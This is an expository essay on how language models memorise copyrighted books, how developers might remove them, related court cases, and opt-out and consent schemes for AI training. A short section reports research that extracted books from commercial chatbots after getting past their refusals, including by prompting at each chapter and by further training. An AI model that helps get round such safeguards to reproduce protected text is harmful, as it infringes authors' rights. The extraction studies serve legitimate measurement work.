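Models retain only a faint trace of most texts, but they retain whole passages of some. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights hold that text in some form, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces the text in its output. A long output passage that matches a book almost word for word is overwhelming evidence of memorisation. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, because shorter matches may be common phrases. Failure to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model has not memorised it, since a model may hold text that nobody has managed to extract.

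Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They divided each book into overlapping 100-token passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least one in a thousand. To check the method, they ran it on books published after the models' training and on a model not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only memorised passages they found in these checks were copyright notices and famous quotations.

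Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, though the amount it had memorised varied widely between books. It had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% of *The Alchemist* and 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. The figure for *Beloved* rose to nearly 80% when the researchers gave the model longer stretches of the book to continue, so the lower numbers understate how much of the text the model's weights contain. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages.

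Memorisation also varies widely between models. DeepSeek V1 and Qwen 2.5, two Chinese models of similar size, had memorised 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*. Larger models generally memorise more than small ones, and each generation of Llama memorised more than the last. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, counted passages that were nearly but not exactly right and found the same pattern between books. The models had memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, which hardly any of them had memorised.

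Because of these differences, two authors making the same legal claim in an American court can have very different grounds for complaint. Richard Kadrey, whose name is on the suit against Meta, wrote *Sandman Slim*, and none of the 14 models had memorised as much as 0.4% of it. That fits Judge Chhabria's finding that tests had recovered about 50 words at most. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, who was a plaintiff in the same suit.

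Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and compared the result with the original. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run |
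|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to overcome their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. *Harry Potter* is not typical. The researchers chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, yet most runs recovered 10% of the book or less. Even 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words, however. The researchers recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its Claude app by late November 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

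People preparing lawsuits have taken an interest in a higher set of figures, which they should treat with care. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further on some books, then tested them on 81 others. It reports that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that this measure counts any match of five words or more. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a capable model could rebuild short phrases from them. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported 20% to 51% coverage of the book, although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words.

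Cooper has written competing studies, but these points about the method can be checked and seem right. The researchers could have answered them by running the same test on books published after the models were trained, but they did not. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, of up to about 460 words, are genuine, and accepts the more general finding that further training can bring out text that a chatbot normally withholds.

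### Repairing a finished model

A developer that receives an objection after training has four options, and only retraining without the work undoes its effect on the weights. The developer restarts training from a copy of the weights saved before the model was trained on the text, or from the beginning. Because developers mix their texts together, that copy may come from near the start of the run. Barbara Rasin, a law student writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, argues that a genuine right to opt out would require retraining after every objection, and that the big companies are unlikely to agree to this. A developer could collect objections and retrain once for all of them, but that is close to waiting for the next model.

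Even retraining a model without the file of a book may leave some of the book's text in it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both containing famous quotations that appear all over the web. Removing the file of the novel would not remove those quotations. A developer that wants to leave out the work, and not just one copy of it, has to search its whole dataset for passages from it, and a register of fingerprints would help with that search.

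Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished weights until the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the text. A simple version reverses the training step on the unwanted passages, making the model less likely to produce them, while ordinary training on other text preserves its general abilities. In the toy example, the developer would lower the weight from 5 without knowing to stop at 4. The developer cannot compare the result with a model trained without the book, because training that model would make unlearning unnecessary.

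So the developer has to test whether the model still produces the text, and such tests can mislead. When Ahmed and colleagues started GPT-4.1 at the beginning of *Harry Potter*, it stopped after the first chapter, but they recovered more by starting it at the beginning of each later chapter. Cooper's point about further training raises the same doubt. Neither result comes from a model that had gone through unlearning, but both show that a model can hold text that it does not produce in an ordinary test. An author who accepts unlearning as a remedy should ask how hard the developer tried to recover the book.

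Output filters leave a model's weights unchanged and block answers that repeat too much of a protected text. They are cheap, and a developer can add a book the day its owner complains. They also address a legal risk that seems to be growing. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that Advocate General Szpunar suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. Filters had already helped Anthropic in *Bartz*.

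But filters can fail, as the table of commercial models shows, and they look only for copied wording. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, Ahmed and colleagues recovered none of the book's text, but the output had the novel's characters and retold its opening scene in other words, which a filter for matching passages would have let through. A filter also doesn't help an author who objects to the training itself, and nobody can install one on weights that other people already have on their own computers.

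The last option is to leave the work out of the next model. This costs almost nothing and removes the file completely, provided the developer also deletes it from the datasets it will use again. Rasin points out that a withdrawn book can still influence the next model, because developers train new models partly on text that older models have written. A company may soon retire the old model from its own service, but people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them indefinitely. The version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the researchers tested, for example, dates from February 2025 and had left the Claude app about nine months later.

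### Whether the weights contain a copy

An owner who objects late may still have a legal claim against the finished model, depending on whether the weights contain a copy of the work. According to Lemley and Cooper (2026) in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, if the weights contain a copy, the developer copied the work by making the model, and anyone who downloads the model copies the work too, even if no user ever sees any of the text. If the weights hold only information from which the model could assemble the work, they say, the copy is made when the model outputs the work, and the model itself probably does not infringe. In the United States, fair use might still excuse a copy in the weights.

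In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions on whether an AI model can itself be a copy of the works it was trained on. In GEMA v. OpenAI, brought by the German society that licenses music for composers and lyricists, the Munich regional court found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics and also reproduced them in its answers. OpenAI appealed. In Getty Images v. Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photo agency's pictures. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

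The Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that the court ordered the company to pay damages. The judges compared a model with a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording. Such files discard some detail but still store the picture or song, according to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, which a British journalists' union publishes. Contrary to the London ruling, the judges treated memorisation in the model as a reproduction in Germany. They also found that Suno had infringed by copying the songs for training in the United States. Training abroad did not protect Suno, though it had partly protected Stability AI in London.

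No American court has decided whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper expect judges to apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work without much difficulty. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though the prediction does not simply favour developers. On this test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. The test could also explain part of the difference between the Munich and London rulings, if a chatbot recites lyrics on request and an image generator does not reproduce particular photographs.

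The comparison with Google Books helps developers less if the weights contain copies. The authors who sued Google argued that hackers might steal the scans, and the Second Circuit rejected this partly because Google guarded them with the same systems it used for its own confidential information. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues note that people can recover some books from a model, though they doubt that anyone would pirate a novel this way when easier methods exist.

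If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, an author who objects after the copying would also have a stronger remedy than a withdrawal form. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work and order the destruction of infringing copies, as they have with bootleg DVDs. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues think courts could also order the destruction of a model. The author would have to show that the model in question had memorised their book. Because memorisation varies so much between models and books, the researchers consider class actions a poor fit for such claims, which leaves most authors to prove their own cases.

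### One book among trillions of words

Developers can reply that one book hardly matters. In a training run of ten trillion tokens, a novel of 100,000 tokens is one part in a hundred million. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages that researchers sampled at random from Books3. If the model would be practically the same without the novel, the novel's author loses little when the company refuses to retrain, and retraining over one objection would be very wasteful.

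This is a good argument against retraining but a poor one against honouring objections that arrive in time, because the less a book contributes, the less the developer loses by leaving it out. Models also memorise some books almost whole, which the average doesn't show. The owners of those books can't easily predict this. Popularity makes it more likely, but measured memorisation of the same novel was 49% in one model and under 6% in two others.

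Memorisation is also only one way a book can influence a model. GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones* shows that a model can use a book's characters and plot without repeating its sentences. Judge Chhabria's worry about machine-written books flooding the market does not depend on any single book. A model may not need any particular thriller to write thrillers, but it needs some. If developers could dismiss each author's objection because that author's book is a tiny fraction of the training data, they could dismiss every objection.

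### What a pause would have to look like

When Google paused its scanning in 2005, it protected every in-copyright book it had not yet reached, because it could not index a book it had not scanned. An AI developer that paused only its collection of new texts would protect far fewer works, since it may already have gathered most of what it plans to use. A useful pause also has to delay the start of training, and objections have to apply to texts the company already has.

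Suppose a company gathers a dataset during 2026 that includes a novel. On 4 January 2027 it announces an 82-day opt-out window, the same length as Google's, ending on 27 March. It trains its model from 1 May to 31 July and releases it on 1 September. It plans to start training another in February 2028. The effect of the author's objection depends on its date.

| The author objects on | What the company can do |
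|---|---|
| 10 February 2027 | Delete the novel from the dataset before training |
| 20 April 2027 | The same, if it still accepts objections after the window has closed |
| 15 June 2027 | Leave the novel out of the rest of the run, while earlier updates remain |
| 10 October 2027 | Filter the released model's output and leave the novel out of the 2028 model |

If the company followed Google's 2005 terms literally, the author who objected on 10 February would gain nothing, because Google promised not to scan listed books and this company had already copied the novel in 2026. The safest time to ask owners is before collecting their works. After that, the company has to delete the listed works from every dataset it intends to use, including those it got from someone else.

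The pause also has to last longer than the opt-out window. Google only had to skip a listed title when a library supplied the book. A developer has to search trillions of tokens for the listed works, including copies that have lost their titles and ISBNs, and then check the result. The developer in the example has five weeks to do this, from 27 March to 1 May. If the search takes until June, training should wait until then.

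Owners also need enough time to opt out, and Google's 82 days was already short for a publisher with hundreds of titles to list. Owners who missed that deadline could still have their books removed from snippet view, but those who miss a training deadline can undo much less, so they should get more time than Google gave.

A pause need not stop all of a company's work. Google kept scanning public-domain books during its 2005 pause, and an AI developer can prepare or train on public-domain and licensed texts while it waits. It can also open the opt-out window while it is still designing the model. Competitors that do not wait would still gain an advantage, which is a reason to require the pause by law rather than rely on companies to pause voluntarily.

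The window has to reopen for each model, because new books will have appeared, copyrights will have passed to heirs, and the new model may do things that the first notice did not mention. The company should carry old objections forward so that owners don't have to repeat them. But if an owner ignored a notice about a chatbot in 2027, the company should not treat that silence as a response to a notice about a model that writes novels in 2028.

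Nobody outside the company can easily check any of this. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, notes that rights holders have no independent way to inspect a training dataset, and that in the EU their only routine source of information is the summary developers must publish. He connects this to an old difficulty in governing technology, which is that people can change a technology most easily at the beginning, when they know least about its effects. For a training run, the last easy time to remove works is just before the first weight update. An auditor who compared the dataset with the list of objections at that point could still have the company delete any works it had missed.

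## Limiting the use to the purpose that was announced

After a developer deletes the works of everyone who objected, it still has to decide which uses the remaining owners have allowed. In August 2005, Google described a single use, a search index with snippets. A rights holder who read the announcement and did nothing had tolerated a search service. Google did not ask about other uses of the scans or promise to avoid them.

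Scans made for one purpose are easy to reuse for another. In 2010 Google used its scans for a phrase-counting ngrams tool, and few owners are likely to have minded. Many more would have wanted Google to ask before using the scans to train a model that can write books. The 2015 fair-use ruling doesn't cover every later use of the scans, because fair use is judged separately for each use. A company that relies on fair use therefore has to justify each new use, just as a company that relies on owners' silence has to announce it.

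### What the settlement allowed behind the scenes

The *Amended Settlement Agreement* (2009) between Google and the plaintiffs would have permitted much wider use. Judge Chin rejected it, so it never took effect, but its clauses on non-display use are the closest the Google Books documents come to addressing model training.

The ASA divided Google's uses of a scan into display and non-display uses. Section 1.94 defined non-display uses as those that showed the public none of a book's protected wording. Its examples were showing a book's bibliographic details, reporting how many times a search term appears and where, indexing books by place, listing a chapter's key terms, and "internal research and development using Digital Copies". A digital copy included the page images and the extracted text, and the definition of non-display uses did not limit the subject of the research.

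Section 2.2 authorised both kinds of use in Google's book search and its other products, and section 1.67 included future products built on technology not yet known among these. Section 3.4(a) also allowed non-display uses of "No Display Books", the category where Google would at first put every book still on sale. A publisher that ignored the settlement would therefore have kept the pages of an in-print novel from the public but let Google's researchers work on the full text.

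Under section 3.5(b)(i), owners could at any time exclude a book from display uses, from the ways Google earned money on books, and from a feature for sharing readers' annotations. They could not exclude it from non-display uses, including the research, without having the scan removed. For books that Google had already scanned, the right of removal would have expired.

| Owner's request about a book already scanned | Effect under the ASA |
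|---|---|
| Exclude from display uses, at any time | Google stops showing the text within 30 days but may continue non-display uses |
| Remove, by 5 April 2011 | Neither Google nor its full partner libraries can use the scan, apart from keeping back-ups |
| Remove, from 6 April 2011 to 9 March 2012 | Google can use the scan only to serve partner libraries and to host a research collection |
| Remove, after 9 March 2012 | Google may refuse, and the owner can only stop display uses |

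An author who first worried about language models when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would have been more than ten years too late. Owners had one collective way to end the research. If Google had launched neither subscriptions nor sales of individual books within five years, the Book Rights Registry could have ended Google's right to make any use of the scans.

Lawyers could have argued over whether these clauses covered training a model like Gemini. Training takes place inside the company and doesn't display the text to anyone, so it fits the research example well. An author could have replied that building a commercial chatbot is more than research, and that section 2.2 allowed only the activities the ASA set out. The author's case would have been stronger if the chatbot reproduced text from the book. Section 1.55 treated as few as three consecutive words of protected text as a book's expression.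 A chatbot that reproduced a page of a novel would therefore have gone beyond non-display use, unless Google could show that the words came from the model's weights and not from Google's digital copies.

The *Amended Settlement Agreement* was far stricter with other researchers than with Google. It let scholars analyse the scans by computer, for example to study how syntax changes over time or to improve automatic translation, as long as they did not read the books. They had to describe each project in enough detail to show that it met this condition. Scholars from outside the partner libraries needed one of those libraries to register them and take responsibility for their work, and a company needed written consent from both Google and the registry. The parties therefore tied other researchers' computer processing to a stated purpose, but they did not apply such a rule to Google's own research.

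### The lawsuit over Google Books and Gemini

On 10 July 2026 the publishers Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier, the novelist Scott Turow and his company sued Google in New York. Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Google trained Gemini on works it held for limited purposes and on pirated copies. The Association of American Publishers, which paid for the publishers' case in 2005, also announced the new suit. According to SCC Online's *Publishers, Author Scott Turow File Class Action Against Google*, the plaintiffs want to represent owners of registered copyrights in books and journal articles that Google copied for Gemini. They ask for damages, the destruction of infringing copies, and disclosure of what Google trained on.

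The plaintiffs challenge the change of purpose separately from the training. They argue that copying a book out of Google Books to build a training collection infringed copyright, whatever Google did with the copy afterwards. They could win on that claim even if the court agreed with Judge Alsup that training itself is fair use.

The complaint covers copies from several sources, and the case for each is different. It also does not distinguish between the books in Google Books that Google scanned from libraries and those that publishers sent in.

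| Source of the copies | What owners had agreed to | What the plaintiffs rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Books scanned from libraries | Nothing | Their reading of the 2015 ruling |
| Files that publishers supplied for Google Books, Play Books and Scholar | Search, previews or e-book sales | Limits on the permission, and internal Google documents about Play Books |
| Copies on pirate sites or behind paywalls | Nothing that covered Google | The contents of a dataset that Google built |

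Google had no agreement with copyright owners covering the library scans, so it had no agreed terms to exceed. The plaintiffs say the 2015 ruling excused the copying only for search and snippets, so any other use of the scans lacks a legal basis. The Second Circuit tied its reasoning to search, but it had no reason to decide whether Google could use the scans to train a model, so the ruling leaves that question open. A court would have to weigh the four fair-use factors again, and the American judges who have done so for AI training disagree with one another.

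The claim about publishers' own files is stronger, because the owners had agreed to a specific use. Publishers supply e-books to Google Play Books, for example, so that Google can sell them. The plaintiffs quote internal Google documents that called using these books for AI "highly problematic for Google" and estimated possible fines at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Another document listed "restrictive licenses for certain partner Books content" among the problems. The word "certain" suggests that some contracts restricted Google more than others, so each publisher's terms may have to be read separately. The plaintiffs also quote Gemini's lead engineer: "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess". If the quotation is accurate and in context, the company treated having a file as enough to use it for something new.

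The quoted documents about these risks concern Play Books. They do not show that Google trained on library scans, which would be the most direct link to the 2005 offer.

Cader (2026), in *Publishers File Novel, Winnable AI Suit, Alleging Google Raided Google Books*, argues that if the facts hold, the copying is clear infringement outside any conceivable fair-use defence. This claim is too confident about the library scans, for which the defence has already succeeded once. It may be right about files supplied under a contract that forbids other uses, but Google could still argue that breaking a contract is separate from infringing copyright, and that fair use does not depend on the owner's permission.

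On pirated copies, the plaintiffs point to LaMDA, a 2021 Google model they describe as a forerunner of Gemini. They say 12.5% of its training documents came from C4, Google's cleaned-up selection from Common Crawl's web archive. C4 included text from a web address belonging to Z-Library, a pirate library whose domains American authorities later seized, and from Scribd, a subscription library. C4 is public, so anyone can check its contents. According to the complaint, Google stopped naming its sources in early 2023, so it is much harder to establish what went into later Gemini models.

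Some of the plaintiffs' other evidence is weaker than it looks. When they asked Gemini about N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*, it answered that its details came from the book's text in its training data. A chatbot has no list of its training files, so its answer is not a record of them. Their evidence from an economics textbook by N. Gregory Mankiw is stronger. When asked for a section by its title, Gemini produced several paragraphs that match the book almost word for word, which is good evidence that the model had memorised them. But the match doesn't show whether the text came from a library scan, an e-book, a pirate site or a student's notes. The plaintiffs need Google's records to prove that it broke a limit on one set of copies, so they have asked for disclosure.

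Southern (2026) points out in *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* that blocking AI crawlers would not have protected a publisher against either route described in the complaint.

Google did not comment when the publishers sued, according to TheWrap's *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI* and The Next Web's *Publishers sue Google over Gemini AI training*. The court dispute has so far been about where to hear the case. Hachette and Cengage first tried to join a class action that authors had brought against Google in California. Google replied that they could file their own case instead, according to Weld (2026) in *Google Says Publishers Shouldn't 'Hijack' AI Copyright Suit*. When they sued in New York and withdrew in California, Google (2026) protested to the Californian judge that nothing in her case had changed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's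 *hachette book group v google* reports that she refused Google's request for legal fees but expressed concern about a new suit "3,000 miles away".

Google then asked to move the New York case to California. In its *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference* (2026), Google wrote that the publishers did not deny having accepted the California district before. PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026) reports that Judge Loretta Preska heard argument on 8 October and reserved her decision, and that judges had recently sent two similar suits against Meta from New York to California. No court has yet ruled on whether Google did what the plaintiffs allege. Google's June 2026 policy paper argues that training on publicly available web data is fair use, but that argument would not by itself cover files that publishers had supplied privately.

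### An opt-out that stops at one department

Website owners have faced a similar change of purpose. For years they let Google's crawler read their pages so that people could find those pages. In 2023 Google disclosed that it was also using text its crawler collected to train generative AI. That September it introduced an opt-out tag called Google-Extended.

France's competition authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024, partly over how it had handled this change. The authority found that Google had trained the chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, on news publishers' pages without telling them. Until Google introduced Google-Extended, publishers could not refuse without affecting how Google's other services showed their content. The fine was for breaking Google's 2022 commitments about negotiating with news publishers, so the authority did not decide whether the training infringed copyright.

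Google-Extended also covers only part of Google's AI training. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice-president of Google DeepMind, testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business that the opt-out applied only to Google DeepMind's work. Pixel Envy's *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google's A.I. Training* quotes the original report by Davey Alba of Bloomberg. The search division could still train its own AI products, such as the AI Overviews above search results, on pages whose owners had opted out. A publisher who wanted to appear in Google's search results therefore had to accept some AI training.

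Google had limited the opt-out by department rather than by purpose. An owner who refuses "AI training" is unlikely to care which team does it. The new shared training signal will have the same limit, because Google plans to treat it as a block on Google-Extended.

The Department of Justice also showed Collins a document about Gemini's training data. Bloomberg reported that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens by filtering out material that publishers had opted out. A developer can therefore apply opt-outs to a large dataset before training, and doing so can remove much of the text.

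Pixel Envy concluded that opt-outs had removed half of the data Google uses to train its AI models, and that at least half of publishers disapprove. The quoted passage supports neither claim. Its total of 160 billion tokens was probably only one part of the training data, since a training run of ten trillion tokens would be more than 60 times larger. The share of tokens removed also doesn't show what share of publishers opted out, because a few newspapers with large archives could account for most of the 80 billion removed tokens while thousands of small sites did not opt out.

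The British competition regulator's June 2026 order on AI search features closes part of the gap Collins described, because it lets British news sites keep their articles out of AI answers without leaving search. The New York plaintiffs allege a more basic failure, that Google ignored several publishers' instructions not to scrape their pages for AI.

### Harvard's public-domain books

A change of purpose needs no consent when nobody holds the copyright. In June 2025 Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes, about 242 billion tokens, for AI training. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti et al., 2025) describes the collection. The text came from Google's scans of 1,075,899 volumes in Harvard's library, and the team held back about 9% that it could not identify as public domain.

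The purpose of these scans changed from search to training, as the New York plaintiffs allege happened with their books. In Harvard's case there was no rights holder whose silence had to be interpreted, but the team still had to work out which books were out of copyright, and a mistake would put a copyrighted book into datasets around the world. Copyright terms also vary by country, so a book can be out of copyright in one and still protected in another.

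The collection is larger than the dataset shown to Collins, but it can't replace books in copyright because its texts predate recent science and present-day speech. The New York plaintiffs quote a Google document reporting that training a model on public-domain books alone "resulted in lower performance on several benchmarks". Developers who want newer books have to decide whose permission they need, and for what.

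### Asking about each purpose

If owners could answer separately for each use, a company would not have to guess what their silence or agreement covered. An author might allow search, snippets and linguistic research but refuse the training of a model that writes novels. The IETF drafts already let a website treat training differently from search.

Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, object to a yes-or-no choice at the training stage. They work at Sony AI, part of a group that owns large music and film catalogues and would gain from more nuanced opt-in controls. They argue that agreeing permanently covers every future use of the model, while refusing rules out uses the owner might have welcomed. Once a company trains later models on text or music that the first model produced, it no longer needs the original work, and the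 owner loses any remaining influence.

The researchers also point out that a single answer has to serve people with different interests. Several singers, a songwriter and a producer may all hold rights in one song. A hobby painter who posts pictures online may want different terms from a musician under contract. Copyright usually does not protect some things artists care about, such as a recognisable style.

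One proposal is to ask for consent at inference, when a finished model answers a user's request. A work would stay off limits unless its owners had agreed, and they could attach conditions. Suppose a songwriter allows her songs to be used for teaching but not advertising, and a user asks a music generator for a tune based on one of them. Before the model produces anything, a software agent checks the request against her conditions. It allows the tune for a guitar lesson and refuses it for a jingle.

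This could also make late objections easier to honour. A service can fetch a song for a permitted request without ever training on it, and withdrawing the song would then be about as easy as deleting a book from Google's index.

The proposal works best when a user names the artist or the work. If someone asks for a sad piano piece, the agent cannot easily tell whose music will shape the result, and Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that tracing an output to particular training examples is technically difficult. The agent also depends on the user being honest about the jingle. Like an output filter, it can do nothing about a model that people have downloaded. An author who objects to training itself still needs a choice at that stage. They accept this, and present inference as an additional point of control.

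Asking about each purpose would also give owners more work. If UBC Press had been asked about four purposes for each of the 435 titles it listed in 2005, it would have had 1,740 decisions to make. Shared rights make agreement less likely. If five people hold rights in a song and each has an independent 80% chance of allowing a given use, all five would allow it only about a third of the time. Someone would then have to store every answer, keep it attached to each copy of the work, and update it when rights changed hands.

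A company could reduce this work by offering a few broad purposes: search with short extracts, research that publishes only findings about the texts, and training a general-purpose model. Each purpose should describe what the company does with the text, so that moving a file to another department doesn't change how it may be used. If a rights holder didn't opt out after an announcement about search, the company could use the text only for search and would have to ask again before training a model on it.

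Even three categories would still be expensive for developers to respect, because a model's weights cannot separate books by permitted use. If a company used one model for both its search engine and its chatbot, it would have to leave every book that owners had cleared only for search out of the training data. Otherwise it would have to train and pay for two models.

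## How many take part, and on what terms, under each default

How much a company loses by letting owners refuse, or by asking them first, depends on how many of them answer. Google appears never to have published how many titles rights holders kept out of the Library Project, during the 2005 window or later, so nobody outside the company can say how many answered that offer. UBC Press's list of 435 titles and its instruction about the rest of its catalogue show only what one publisher requested.

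The nearest substitute is the number of people who opted out of the class settlement that was later rejected, about 6,800. The parties sent 1.26 million notices, but the ratio of opt-outs to notices, about 0.5%, isn't a refusal rate, because some notices went to authors' and publishers' associations. Calculating the rate requires the number of class members, and the plaintiffs told Chin only that there were "hundreds of thousands, or millions". The opt-outs would be 2.3% of a class of 300,000 and 0.2% of a class of three million.

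Leaving the settlement was also different from refusing to have a book scanned. An owner who stayed in could collect a payment and still have Google remove the book, so someone who disliked the scanning had a reason to stay.

### The Anthropic settlement

The settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic* gives better numbers. It covered the books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites and included a fixed list of titles. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records how owners responded.

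| Works on the settlement list | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners claimed payment by 16 April 2026 | 440,490 | 91.3% |
| Owners opted out in time | 1,802 | 0.4% |
| Nobody did either | about 40,000 | about 8% |
| Total | 482,460 | 100% |

Claims in class actions usually come from fewer than 10% of those entitled, according to estimates in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on a blog that warns authors about bad deals. The Anthropic settlement differed partly because each title was worth about $3,000, and partly because of which titles were eligible. A book was on the list only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication and, in most cases, before Anthropic downloaded it. The list left out most of the millions of books Anthropic had downloaded, including those with the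 poorest records.

The settlement's administrator also gathered owners' addresses from writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the ISBN agency and the Copyright Office, and searched the web for the rest. It sent letters and emails that did not bounce to people connected with 99.5% of the works. No developer that scrapes the web has a comparable list of addresses, so 91.3% is close to the most that any request to owners could achieve.

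Many owners replied only in the last few weeks. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) quotes the lawyers' count that owners had claimed 264,809 works, about 55% of the list, by 19 March. Four weeks later the figure was 91.3%. A company that stopped counting replies on 19 March would have treated the owners of more than a third of the works as silent, although they replied soon after.

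The percentages are of works, not people. One owner's claim can include a title even if its other owner did nothing, and publishers claimed in bulk. Bloomsbury alone has 14,087 titles on the list.

Claimants accepted money for past copying, so the 91.3% does not show consent to training. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), they gave up claims over what Anthropic had acquired and copied up to 25 August 2025, but kept all claims about later conduct and the model's output. Anthropic also stated that none of its commercially released models had been trained on the two pirate collections, and it must destroy the files. Google's settlement, by contrast, would have licensed future use.

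The 0.4% is just as poor a measure of refusal. Owners opted out mainly to sue for more than the settlement would pay. In an earlier *Anthropic Settlement Update*, Writer Beware reported that about a third of those who opted out had joined separate lawsuits, including one with 100 plaintiffs. An author who objected strongly to AI training but didn't want to sue had no reason to opt out and good reason to take the money.

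If any owner of a work opted out, the work left the settlement for all its owners, a rule that could be useful elsewhere. When Daniel Gilbert opted out and sued Anthropic, his publisher Wiley's claim for the book became moot.

### Publishers that asked their authors

Publishers that have licensed their books for AI training have treated their authors in very different ways. Cambridge University Press asked authors to sign an addendum before it licensed their books, and did not count silence as agreement. Ben Denne, who runs its academic books, said in an interview for Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) that the press's existing contracts probably covered such licences already, under a clause on derivative uses. The press asked anyway because nobody who signed those contracts had known that the technology was coming.

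By January 2025, Cambridge University Press & Assessment had contacted some 17,000 authors, and the majority had opted in. Its *Generative AI*, published later that year, gives the number consulted as more than 40,000 and again reports a majority, with no percentage. It is unclear whether that means a majority of everyone contacted or only of those who replied. If half the authors never answered, a majority of replies could be just over a quarter of those contacted.

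Asking authors for permission was slow and costly. Cambridge University Press has about 45,000 books available, and it set up a team and a new workflow to handle the replies. Its managing director called this a "huge extra investment", according to The Bookseller's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment writes to 20k authors*. Where a book had several contracted authors, all of them had to agree, and Denne said that a "sizable number" of books were stuck because only some had agreed.

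Even Cambridge's scheme doesn't ask everyone. For a volume of essays, the press asks the editors and applies their answer to the contributors, because it considers writing to every contributor impossible. Contracts for new books now include the AI clause by default, and the press removes it if the author asks. Cambridge therefore runs an opt-in for old books and something close to an opt-out for new ones, though authors signing new contracts at least have the document in front of them.

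In November 2024, HarperCollins asked authors to opt in to a deal licensing selected older non-fiction titles for three years of AI training. The fee was $5,000 per title, split evenly between author and publisher, according to Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024). HarperCollins did not name the AI company, but Bloomberg identified it as Microsoft. Neither company appears to have published how many authors accepted. Bloomsbury also asks its authors to opt in and offers them a 20% royalty, according to Jane Friedman's *Bloomsbury notifies authors about AI licensing deal*.

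Johns Hopkins University Press, by contrast, told its authors in the summer of 2025 that it would license their books for AI training unless they opted out by the end of August, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news site. The press had about 3,000 older titles. Its director, Barbara Kline Pope, wrote that AI companies might well already have the books from pirate sites, and that time to make deals might be running out. Authors who opted out had to sign an addendum acknowledging that the work "may suffer" because the press would not use its AI rights. The addendum therefore served as a warning against refusing as well as a record of the refusal. The press has not published the number of opt-outs.

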